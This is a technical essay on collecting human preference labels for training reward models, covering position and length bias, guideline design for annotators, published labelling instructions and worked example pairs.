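A direct test suggests that position affects human annotators much less than it affects some automated judges, if at all. Koo and colleagues gave each of 75 crowd workers 15 pairs in both orders, for a total of 30 comparisons per worker. The workers had to click to reveal answer A before answer B. On average, they chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random choices.

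The comparison with 25% is less reassuring than it looks. Someone who picks at random has no position bias, and an attentive annotator with a real bias can easily score lower. The quantity that matters is the gap between F, the share of pairs in which a person picks the first answer both times, and L, the share in which they pick the second both times. Across both orders, the first-shown answer wins this share of comparisons:

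$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{F - L}{2}$$

Koo and colleagues report only the worse direction, apparently the larger of F and L. If the other share was also 20%, there was no net bias. If it was zero, the favoured position won 60% of the time. Workers may also have remembered a pair when they saw it again, which would have made them look more consistent.

A team can build a similar consistency check into its own collection by repeating some pairs with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with annotators working on smartphones. The study repeated 10% of the pairs, about 1,970, in swapped order and settled each pair by a majority of three votes. With this design, comparing only the majority verdicts could hide individual annotators' biases. Many of the pairs also set a strong model against a weak one, which makes it easy to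 be consistent. Pairs sampled from a single model are likely to be closer in quality.

Automated judges have shown much larger effects. In *EduBench* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first answer 3 to 7 times as often as the second, while QwQ showed little bias. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second, and that GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts most often when the answers were close in quality. *FiRE* (2026) still reports a "non-negligible" position bias in an automated judge of translations. Because the direction of the bias varies between models, these figures can't replace measuring it in people.

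What annotators do before choosing may also affect their choices. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to check answers for ten kinds of error and then give an overall score, and another to give only the score. Overall scores correlated more strongly with the error marks in the first group, which they call a priming effect. But the same people supplied both the marks and the scores in that group, so any personal opinion of an answer would have raised the correlation even without priming. The result is a reason to keep the order of questions the same throughout a collection, since changing it halfway could alter what the labels measure.

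The effect of first impressions is harder to isolate. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though changing the prompt affects neither. The researchers suspect that people form an opinion early and that it influences every later judgment, but they didn't test this. The same pattern would appear if annotators read each answer carefully and then let their overall dislike of it affect all their ratings.

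### What random order does and what it leaves

If the software always puts the new model's answer first, annotators' preference for the first answer is recorded as a preference for the new model. Any trait that is more common in first answers, such as length or a flattering opening, also gets too much reward. Choosing the order at random for each comparison makes position independent of every quality of the answers. Because the reward model isn't given the position either, it can't learn the position bias as a preference for some other trait.

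The Bradley–Terry model can represent position bias as a constant b added to the score of the answer shown first. The table is for an answer that would win 70% of comparisons if annotators had no position bias. The bias is given as how often annotators choose the first of two answers with equal scores.

| First of two equal answers wins | Better answer always first | Better answer always second | Random order |
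|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 61% | 69% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% | 64% |

When the order is fixed, a strong position bias can make the better answer lose most comparisons. When the order is random, the better answer still wins more than half the time, however strong the bias, but by a smaller margin, so the team needs more comparisons to identify it reliably. If the software records which answer came first, the developer can also estimate the bias, b, and remove it when fitting the scores.

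Each annotator needs a separate random draw for the order of the two answers. Suppose three annotators see two equally good answers in the same order, and each picks the first one 60% of the time. The majority will pick the first answer 65% of the time, so voting makes the bias worse. With separate draws, some of these biases would cancel out.

Showing each pair in one order to some annotators and in the reverse order to others balances position within each pair, while random order balances it only on average. This needs at least two judgments per pair, so a team with money for 2,000 judgments can label 2,000 pairs once in random order or 1,000 pairs in both orders. Neither design introduces a position bias into the reward model, and the larger set of prompts will often be more useful. Where several people judge each pair anyway, as in HelpSteer3, balancing the orders requires no extra judgments.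 With three annotators, two see one order, chosen at random, and the third sees the other.

Balancing positions by model is a weaker safeguard. Watts and colleagues had each model supply answer A and answer B equally often. A model's longer answers could still appear more often in one position unless the order of each pair is also randomized.

Annotators' judgments can change over a session, and randomizing the order of answers within each pair doesn't correct for this. Tired annotators may stop checking facts, and people may become stricter as they see more answers. If all the false-premise prompts come last, these changes will mainly affect the pairs where checking matters most. Shuffling the sequence of pairs separately for each annotator spreads fatigue across all kinds of prompt, and recording the time of each judgment lets auditors look for drift. Shuffling doesn't improve the judgments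 people make when tired, so shorter sessions are still needed to reduce fatigue.

Random ordering also doesn't remove biases caused by the answer itself. Lambert describes prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. If an answer opens by praising the user's question, annotators will read that praise whether the answer is shown first or second.

### Testing for a position bias

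When chance decides the order, annotators without a position bias should choose the first-shown answer in 50% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 53%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47}\right)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}180$$

comparisons. A 5-point shift takes about 780 and a 1-point shift nearly 20,000. The formula assumes independent comparisons, so a team with a handful of annotators who each judge hundreds of pairs needs to calculate the rate for each person and look at the spread. If half the annotators lean towards the first answer and half towards the second, the overall rate will be 50%.

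The same kind of cancellation appears in HelpSteer3. Its scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues report a mean of −0.003 and conclude that position bias is low. The last column of the table divides each mean by its standard error. This ratio is rarely above 2 or below −2 by chance alone.

| Subset | Samples | Mean preference | Mean ÷ standard error |
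|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | −6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | −0.3 |

Preferences in the code subset lean clearly towards the first answer, but small leans towards the second answer elsewhere cancel this out. If every coding preference had a strength of 2, where the gradings cluster, the mean would correspond to annotators choosing the first answer 53.2% of the time. This small bias may not come from the annotators. Wang and colleagues point out that they may have put better models first more often. Before looking at the choices, a team should therefore check that each model, and the longer answer, appeared first about half the time.

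A mean of graded preferences can also hide a bias within a single subset. Suppose that in 100 pairs annotators call the first answer slightly better 60 times, the second slightly better 20 times and the second clearly better 20 times. The mean is (−60 + 20 + 40) / 100 = 0, although annotators preferred the first answer in 60% of the pairs. Reward models usually train only on which answer was chosen, so the share of pairs in which annotators chose the first answer is more useful than the mean.

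A team that finds a bias may want to drop the annotators responsible. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried such a filter on judgments of image generators. They asked each annotator how likely system X was to be better than system Y, and then how likely Y was to be better than X. The two estimates should add up to 100%, so the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110% for any of four comparisons. Together with checks on language and repeat submissions, this cut the number of annotators from 60 to 29. The remaining annotators expressed stronger preferences, and their two estimates mirrored each other more closely.

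The filter dealt with the order of the systems in the question, not the order of the images on the screen. It was also one-sided, since someone who answered 30% both times would pass. For preference pairs, the nearest equivalent is to repeat some pairs with the answers swapped and count how often an annotator picks the same position both times. Someone clicking at random would do so half the time. Careful annotators will also do so sometimes when two answers are nearly equal, so a strict cut-off could remove people who find close calls hard while keeping people who are merely decisive. The comparisons left after filtering should still be shown in random order.

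## Writing the guideline and finding out whether annotators follow it

Random order keeps an answer's position from biasing the labels, but the team still has to tell annotators whose standard to use when deciding which answer is better. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In extension, they choose as the designers would if the designers had the time. In evidence, they report on something independent of the designers, such as a fact or the public's preferences. In authority, a representative group of annotators settles a question on the public's behalf, and the designers agree to accept the result.

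| Role | A question that fits it | May designers overrule an annotator? | Should annotators agree with each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits our policy? | Yes, whenever they disagree | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, which answer is true? | Only with better evidence | Yes |
| Evidence about public preferences | Which answer would most people prefer? | Only with better evidence | Not necessarily |
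| Authority | Which answer should the system be able to give? | Not just because they disagree | Not necessarily |

What a team can sensibly put in its guideline depends on the annotators' role. When annotators act as an extension of the team, it can impose any rule, such as a limit of three paragraphs, and drop annotators who ignore it. When annotators give evidence about facts, the team can explain how to check a claim, but if it also tells them which answer is true, it learns nothing from them. When annotators speak for the public, a team that shows them its own preferred choices and drops those who disagree will lose the views it set out to collect.

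Some of these roles can't be combined. Coyne calls extension and authority inconsistent, since annotators can't both copy the designers and act independently of them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want annotators to get the facts right. In that case, an annotator who finds a mistake in the designers' example should go by the facts.

Coyne recommends judging different qualities separately and giving annotators the role that suits each one. Designers should mainly decide style, because no fact settles it and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. The accuracy of a medication dose is a matter of evidence. Under this approach, designers can largely decide how long answers should be, though annotators may know more about what users want. Flattery needs two questions, because whether the user is mistaken is a matter of fact and how gently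 to say so is a matter of style. Asking separate questions costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

OpenAI openly used extension for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote, in a passage Coyne quotes, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic mostly let the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which mixed its researchers' judgment with the workers' own.

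### The texts of published guidelines

Several published documents show how differently teams have instructed annotators. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is a much shorter adaptation of OpenAI's guideline for InstructGPT. Nvidia published its full guidelines with two of its datasets. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each answer, and HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang and colleagues) added rules for comparing answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI intended it partly as a guideline for annotators.

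| Document | Length | Certainty | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mark down long, rambling or repetitive answers | Mark down clear falsehoods | Prefer answers that refute a false premise |
| Lambert, 2023 | No rule | No rule, but look up unfamiliar topics or skip them | No rule |
| HelpSteer2 | Rate wordiness separately from helpfulness | Rate correctness, and your own confidence in that rating | Tick a box about false premises |
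| HelpSteer3 | Usually ignore length; if answers tie, slightly prefer the shorter | Generally prefer the answer that addresses uncertainty | Generally prefer the answer that addresses a false premise |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Be thorough, but avoid redundant text | Rank answers from confident and right to confident and wrong | Present the facts, but don't try to change the user's mind |

The excerpt of annotator instructions printed in the InstructGPT paper comes from the final evaluations, where annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. When they labelled the training data, they had put helpfulness first, so a useful answer with a false claim could beat a true but less useful one. A team that copies the excerpt is therefore copying the rules OpenAI used to evaluate its model, not the ones it used to label training data.

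Under the printed rules, a more truthful or harmless answer normally wins over a more helpful one. The more helpful answer wins only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. An answer that calls the matter "not totally clear" is misleading, and annotators should prefer one that refutes the premise. The excerpt has no rule about praise or about how much hedging a correct answer can contain.

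Coyne objects to the opening of these instructions, which asks annotators to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It doesn't tell them whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of these words. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. OpenAI then defined each term with examples, which answers much of the objection. But for borderline cases it told annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which again allows personal taste to affect their judgments.

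Lambert relied on annotators' personal taste throughout, asking them to choose whichever answer they "personally find more useful" on a scale from 1 to 8, with 4 and 5 for near ties. The instructions describe only two faults in detail: saying the model can do a task without doing it, and drifting into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. An annotator who finds a longer, more confident or more flattering answer more useful can choose it and still follow the instructions. The labels are evidence about public preferences only if the annotators resemble the public.

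HelpSteer2 describes the same checkbox in two ways, which changes what a tick means. In the summary of its rating scales, the box is for answers that fail to address a false premise, but in the detailed instructions it is for prompts "based on a false premise". If an answer corrects the user's false premise, an annotator following the summary would leave the box empty, while one following the detailed instructions would tick it. Anyone who later counts the ticks could mistake good corrections for failures.

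The first Model Spec ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Annotators can use this ranking to compare any two different outcomes, but not two answers that each mix true and false claims. OpenAI also listed considerations for longer and shorter answers, but did not rank them. It wanted users to feel heard and to know that they could believe what they liked, even when the facts contradicted them. Annotators might take this as a reason to prefer the softer of two answers, and this version had no rule that mentioned sycophancy by name.

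A team can start from a published description of how models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but it still has to write rules for comparing faults, because annotators often have to choose between two answers that both fall short of the description. OpenAI announced a major update to the Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The rules that thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include "Don't be sycophantic" and, at a lower level of authority, "Express uncertainty". The Decoder quotes OpenAI's aim that models should behave more like "a firm sounding board" than a sponge that gives out praise. By March 2026, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI was calling the document its formal framework for model behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it.

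### Assembling a usable guideline

Ranked criteria help annotators when each answer is better in a different way. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity. Overall helpfulness sums up the other four, so annotators can't use it to decide between them. Correctness covers following the user's instructions and getting the facts right, and annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more.

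Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company report in at most 50 words. Answer A has 46 words but gives the profit as £3 million when the report has £2 million. Answer B has 58 words, and all its figures are right. Wang and colleagues tell annotators to weigh the overall impact of mistakes instead of counting them. In their example, about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England with the right date and city. This instruction helps less with the summaries, where annotators have to compare a wrong figure with eight extra words. Under InstructGPT's conflict rule, B wins because A isn't much more helpful and its error isn't slight.

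A team can include this pair in its guideline as a worked example, along with the reason for choosing B. It can then add a second version, with one detail changed so that the choice reverses, to show annotators where the boundary lies. For example, if A had only rounded £2.04 million to £2 million, A would win because it kept to the word limit.

A single example without an explanation can teach annotators the wrong rule. In an example from HelpSteer2, a user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" scores 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning scores 3. Wang and colleagues printed the scores without reasons, so annotators could conclude that they should reward answers in the requested form, or short answers generally.

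The guideline should also set the order of work. HelpSteer3's annotators first flagged prompts that they shouldn't judge. They then rated each answer on five scales, explained its helpfulness score without mentioning the other answer, and finally compared the two. They could check facts with a search engine but not a chatbot. Rating the answers separately makes annotators look at both before choosing. But the questions they answer first may influence their overall judgment, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment on checking for errors suggests.

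A written reason shows whether an annotator understood the rules. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked annotators for reasons of 10 to 50 words that began by saying which answer was better and by how much. For the company report, an annotator might write, "Response B is better than Response A because A misstates the profit, which matters more than B's extra eight words." An annotator who chose on first impressions could still write a plausible reason afterwards, so a reason is weaker evidence of why an annotator chose an answer than of whether they understood the rules.

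The grades of preference need clear boundaries too. In HelpSteer3, "slightly better" covers a difference of 0 to 1 point in helpfulness, "better" 1 to 2 points, and "much better" 2 or more, so a one-point difference fits two grades. This overlap matters if the team trains on the grades or uses them to measure agreement, but not if the reward model is trained only on which answer was preferred.

Annotators will find cases that the guideline doesn't cover. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a practical guide from a company that supplies annotators, recommends numbered versions and a spreadsheet of clarifications. Mercor warns that rulings scattered through a chat channel make it hard for newcomers to catch up. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT also changed during the project, as its researchers corrected confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. Continuing the example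 of the summaries, a log might look like this:

| Version | Date | Annotators' question | Ruling | Earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9 March | If both answers exceed the word limit, does the closer one win? | Only if they are equally accurate | Relabel 40 pairs |
| 1.2 | 16 March | Does rounding count as a factual mistake? | Not unless the user asked for exact figures | Keep; no earlier choice depended on rounding |

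The software should store the guideline's version number with each label so that the team can find the labels a new ruling affects. The annotators' role determines what goes in the log. If they represent the public, the team can clarify the procedure, but ruling on which answer to prefer would replace the annotators' judgment with the team's.

### Evidence that instruction changes choices

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn to apply a particular standard when comparing two courses of action. People compared routes for a vehicle on a grid, not text answers. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

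Those rules allow two reasonable ways to compare short stretches of driving. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. On one route, it collects a coin but ends up six moves from the goal. On the other, it drives straight and has two moves left. The first route has the higher score so far, −2 against −3. If the vehicle then takes the shortest way to the goal, the first route ends with 42 points and the second with 45. People who add up the points so far should choose the first route, and people who judge the quality of the driving should choose the second.

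Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one standard. Showing people the relevant score for each route brought their choices close to the intended standard, but a team collecting real data couldn't do this because the scores are what it wants to learn. Training people to apply a standard also worked well, but in a follow-up experiment the effect disappeared when people had to apply their training to a new task, which the researchers suspect was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some combinations of standard and setting.

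These experiments support training annotators rather than rewording the question, and they support having annotators practise on the kinds of prompt they will later judge. They can't show how much a guideline changes choices between written answers, because the standards they compare differ only when people judge a sequence of actions, and most preference data for language models concerns a single answer. Coyne lists the effect of instructions on annotators among the questions that still need empirical work.

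Studies cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people often change their choices when they believe a system will learn from them. Some override their own judgment to teach the system a norm they think it should have. "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer should the model learn to give?" may therefore produce different labels, so a team should use the same question throughout a collection.

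HelpSteer2 provides evidence from written answers, though not from a controlled experiment. During collection, Wang and colleagues and their vendor clarified difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness and from 0.169 to 0.387 for coherence. But the vendor also reviewed every annotation at least twice and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. When the first three ratings were far apart, it recruited two more annotators, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most.

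Keeping the closest ratings raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 was much smaller because only about a fifth of the samples had five annotators, judging by the average of 3.41 per sample. The clarifications may have helped, but their effect can't be separated from the effect of keeping the closest ratings in the published figures.

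The reasons annotators wrote for HelpSteer3 also suggest that special instructions influence them. Under the coding guideline, annotators had to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0% of the reasons for coding choices and 31.3% of those for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guideline, but coding answers were also about a fifth longer and different people judged them, so the instruction may not fully explain it.

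Even a limit on the length of annotators' written reasons can affect such counts. Reasons in Nvidia's previous preference dataset averaged 483 characters, and 67.7% of them contained words about correctness. With HelpSteer3's limit of one or two sentences, the average fell to 215 characters and the share to 49.4%. Annotators may have cared just as much about correctness but had less room to mention it.

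### Biases that a guideline can add

A rule against one bias can create the opposite one. HelpSteer3 instructed annotators to slightly prefer the shorter answer when they considered two answers tied. Suppose they apply this rule to 20% of pairs, and length makes no difference in the other 80%. The shorter answer then wins 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of all comparisons. Standard Bradley–Terry training ignores the strength of a preference, so the reward model learns a 60/40 tilt towards shorter answers, as large as the tilt in the earlier example of sycophancy. Excluding tied pairs from training would avoid this.

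Rules about which prompts to skip can also leave gaps. Wang and colleagues had annotators flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave the answers unrated. This spares annotators from judging advice they may not be qualified to judge. It also removes many of the prompts where agreeing with a mistaken user could do serious harm, such as a request for antibiotics to treat flu. A team that needs labels for those prompts has to send them to qualified annotators.

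### Checking that annotators follow the rules

OpenAI tested candidate annotators for InstructGPT before hiring them. The candidates came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. They flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI compared their judgments with its researchers'. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6, but made the final selection subjectively.

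This kind of test suits extension because it selects people who choose as the researchers do. But it can also pass on the researchers' own habits. If they tend to prefer longer answers, candidates who do too will score higher. Control pairs, in which the right choice is known and the answers differ mainly in one fault, reduce this risk. For factual questions, the right choice should rest on a checked source, so that annotators don't have to match the researchers' opinions.

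A short test will misclassify many people. Suppose the pass mark is 75%. With 20 independent pairs, a candidate whose long-run accuracy is 70% has a 42% chance of passing, and one whose long-run accuracy is 80% has a 20% chance of failing. With 100 pairs, these risks fall to about 16% and 9%. A team can spread the extra pairs over the first weeks of work instead of lengthening the entrance test.

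The team should look at who missed which control pairs as well as the total number of mistakes. If most annotators miss the same pair, the rule is probably unclear or the answer marked correct is wrong. If one annotator misses many pairs that others get right, that person may need more training. Before removing an annotator, the team should read that person's written reasons, because the annotator may have noticed something the designers missed.

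Control pairs can show whether annotators follow a rule, but not whether the rule made the difference, since some would have chosen correctly anyway. To measure the rule's effect, a team can randomly divide its annotators into two groups, give only one group the rule, and have both judge the same pairs. About 390 independent judgments per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often annotators choose the faulty answer, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

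Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, which raises the number. If each annotator judges m pairs, the required total increases by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same annotator. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The team would need about 755 judgments in each group, or 38 annotators. It should also include pairs that the rule is not supposed to affect. A rule against padding, for example, needs a test on pairs where the longer answer is better because it contains something the user needs.

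## Instructions about length

Annotators tend to choose the longer of two answers, and often the longer answer is better. A guideline on length therefore has to discourage annotators from rewarding padding without leading them to mark down detail that the user needs.

### How often the longer answer wins

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that much of the reward gain in RLHF comes from longer answers. One of its three datasets was WebGPT, which has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. The longer answer won only 55.7% of them. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Training with PPO then raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores for answers of similar length, and the rest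 came from writing longer ones.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The formula gives the highest reward when an answer reaches the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A model trained on this formula beat the original fine-tuned model in 56% of comparisons, while a model trained with the normal reward model beat it in 58%. On synthetic conversations, the model trained on the formula scored 64% and the one trained with the reward model scored 63%.

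Language models simulating human annotators made these comparisons, and they may favour longer answers. But length can't fully explain the result. The formula-trained model's answers to WebGPT questions averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model made the formula-trained model add description instead of repetition. The experiment shows that some 2023 reward models achieved little more than a crude length target, but it doesn't measure what people wanted.

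Watts and colleagues found that annotators comparing answers in ten Indian languages leaned slightly towards the longer one, and more so as the gap in length grew. When the gap was 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and the annotators' bias was slightly stronger. Beyond 100 words the bias weakened, perhaps because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.

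Other collections of human choices show a length bias close to WebGPT's. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) counted words in 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of answers ranked by people. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the split by length for test pairs from HH-RLHF, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports it for Human-155k, a pool of human preferences.

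| Dataset | Pairs in which people preferred the longer answer |
|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% |
| HH-RLHF test pairs | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | 59% (34% shorter, 7% within ten words of each other) |
| Human-155k | At most 59.7% (40.3% shorter, the rest longer or equal) |

Some collections fall well outside this range. In *HREF* (2024), a test set for how well models follow instructions, always picking the longer answer would have matched people's choices only 43% of the time on average, and more than 50% of the time in just three of eleven task categories. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length, at 956 and 940 characters. A team has to count how often its own annotators choose the longer answer,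 because it can't assume a standard rate.

### Lists and bold text

Formatting shows a similar pattern. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, while bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively. Longer answers have more room for lists, and stronger models may format more, so these gaps don't prove that users were voting for the formatting.

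Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed only in one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. They ran this test on automated judges and reward models but not on people.

They also tested how many biased labels it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest preferred lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list.

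| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Reward model prefers the list |
|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | 79.5% |

Adding biased pairs for bold text, at 0.70% of the data, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. This bias was unusually easy to learn because the added pairs all favored the same formatting and differed in little else, and the rest of the dataset had no lists to offset them. In an ordinary collection, one annotator in a hundred who always picks the bulleted answer would supply a similar share of labels, but those pairs would also differ in content, which should weaken the effect. The result is still a good reason to cover formatting in the guideline, since a fault in a tiny part of the labels can matter.

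### When the longer answer deserves to win

A longer answer can be better because it covers more. If annotators choose longer answers for that reason, a developer should want a 58% win rate for them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate this reason from a preference for length itself. They divided an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is roughly how much of the text a reader couldn't have predicted from the question.

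With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But answers that were filled with broad, unrelated details or repeated the same text three times lost to ordinary answers, so word count alone didn't determine the results. Hu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with people.

The closest experiment with people is in *JudgmentBench*, where practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers later had the model rewrite the weaker piece to be longer than the better one. If the better piece had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the rewrite was 1,800. The same lawyers then judged each pair again.

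They now chose the better piece 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally. If being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of this drop, or 13.3 points. That is about 66% of the better piece's original 20.3-point lead over chance.

The size of the length gap made no clear difference in the original comparisons, so the lawyers may have responded to which piece was longer, regardless of the margin. But a model asked for 1,800 words instead of 1,000 will usually add some analysis along with the padding, so the rewritten pieces may have improved. The researchers warn against attributing the whole effect to bias.

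Evidence from medicine suggests that longer answers aren't always better. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), people comparing answers about clinical cases tended to prefer the longer ones, but preferred answers tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety. A word count can't distinguish a useful caveat from a repeated one, so annotators have to check what the extra text adds.

### A model rule

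A guideline could put it this way:

> Don't reward or penalize an answer for its length alone. Consider what this user would lose without the material the longer answer adds. Respect any length the user asked for. When the two answers are equal in substance, prefer the shorter one. Give credit for lists, bold text and headings only if they make the answer easier to use.

The right length for a response depends on how the user receives it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Someone listening to a voice assistant wants less than someone at a laptop. The guideline should therefore describe the product and its users, and the annotation screen should display formatting as users will see it.

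When users do state a length, models may ignore it. For the same paper, researchers added a word limit to each of 802 prompts, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of the time. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of them. The researchers scored any answer over the limit as an automatic loss, which is too strict for a guideline, as the earlier example of the company report shows. Prompts with length limits may also be rare. Only 3 of the 805 prompts in the original test set had one, so a team may need to add some to its sample if it wants the reward model to learn from them.

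### Three worked pairs

These invented examples show annotators how to apply the rule. Word counts are in brackets.

| User's question | Answer A | Answer B | Verdict and written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk is firm? | Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. (11) | Boiling an egg is a basic kitchen skill, and the timing depends on how you like the yolk. For a firm yolk, boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. Following these steps will give you an egg with a firm yolk. (45) | A is slightly better than B. Both give the same time and cooling step, and the user would lose nothing without B's first and last sentences. |
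| My cake recipe is for a 20 cm round tin. How do I adapt it for a 25 cm one? | Multiply every ingredient by about 1.56, because a 25 cm tin has 1.56 times the area of a 20 cm one. The batter will then be as deep as before, so start checking the cake at the original baking time. (40) | Use more of every ingredient, in the same proportions. (9) | A is much better than B. Without the factor of 1.56, the user can't measure the ingredients, and B doesn't help with the baking time. |
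| How do I clean mould off bathroom tiles with bleach? | Dilute the bleach as the label directs, wipe it on, wait ten minutes and rinse. (15) | Dilute the bleach as the label directs, wipe it on, wait ten minutes and rinse. Open a window, and never combine it with other cleaners, because bleach gives off toxic gas when it meets ammonia or acids such as vinegar. (40) | B is much better than A. The steps are the same, but without B's warning the user might add vinegar and breathe toxic gas. |

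The user in the egg example asked for a firm yolk, so they already know that timing depends on taste and don't need to be told. If they had asked only how long to boil an egg, a longer answer with separate times for soft and firm yolks would be justified.

The user in the cake example doesn't need the explanation about area, but it would help them with a different tin next time. An answer with a removable clause can still be much better than a vague one.

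The bleach example is the easiest to get wrong. An annotator who checks only whether each answer explains how to remove mould might call them equal and choose A because it is shorter. Asking what the user would lose by reading only A makes the annotator consider B's warning about toxic gas. If B's extra sentence had only recommended a professional cleaner, A would win. If the user had asked for no more than 20 words, B should still win because the risk of toxic gas matters more than exceeding the limit. A good answer, though, could have included a short warning within the limit.

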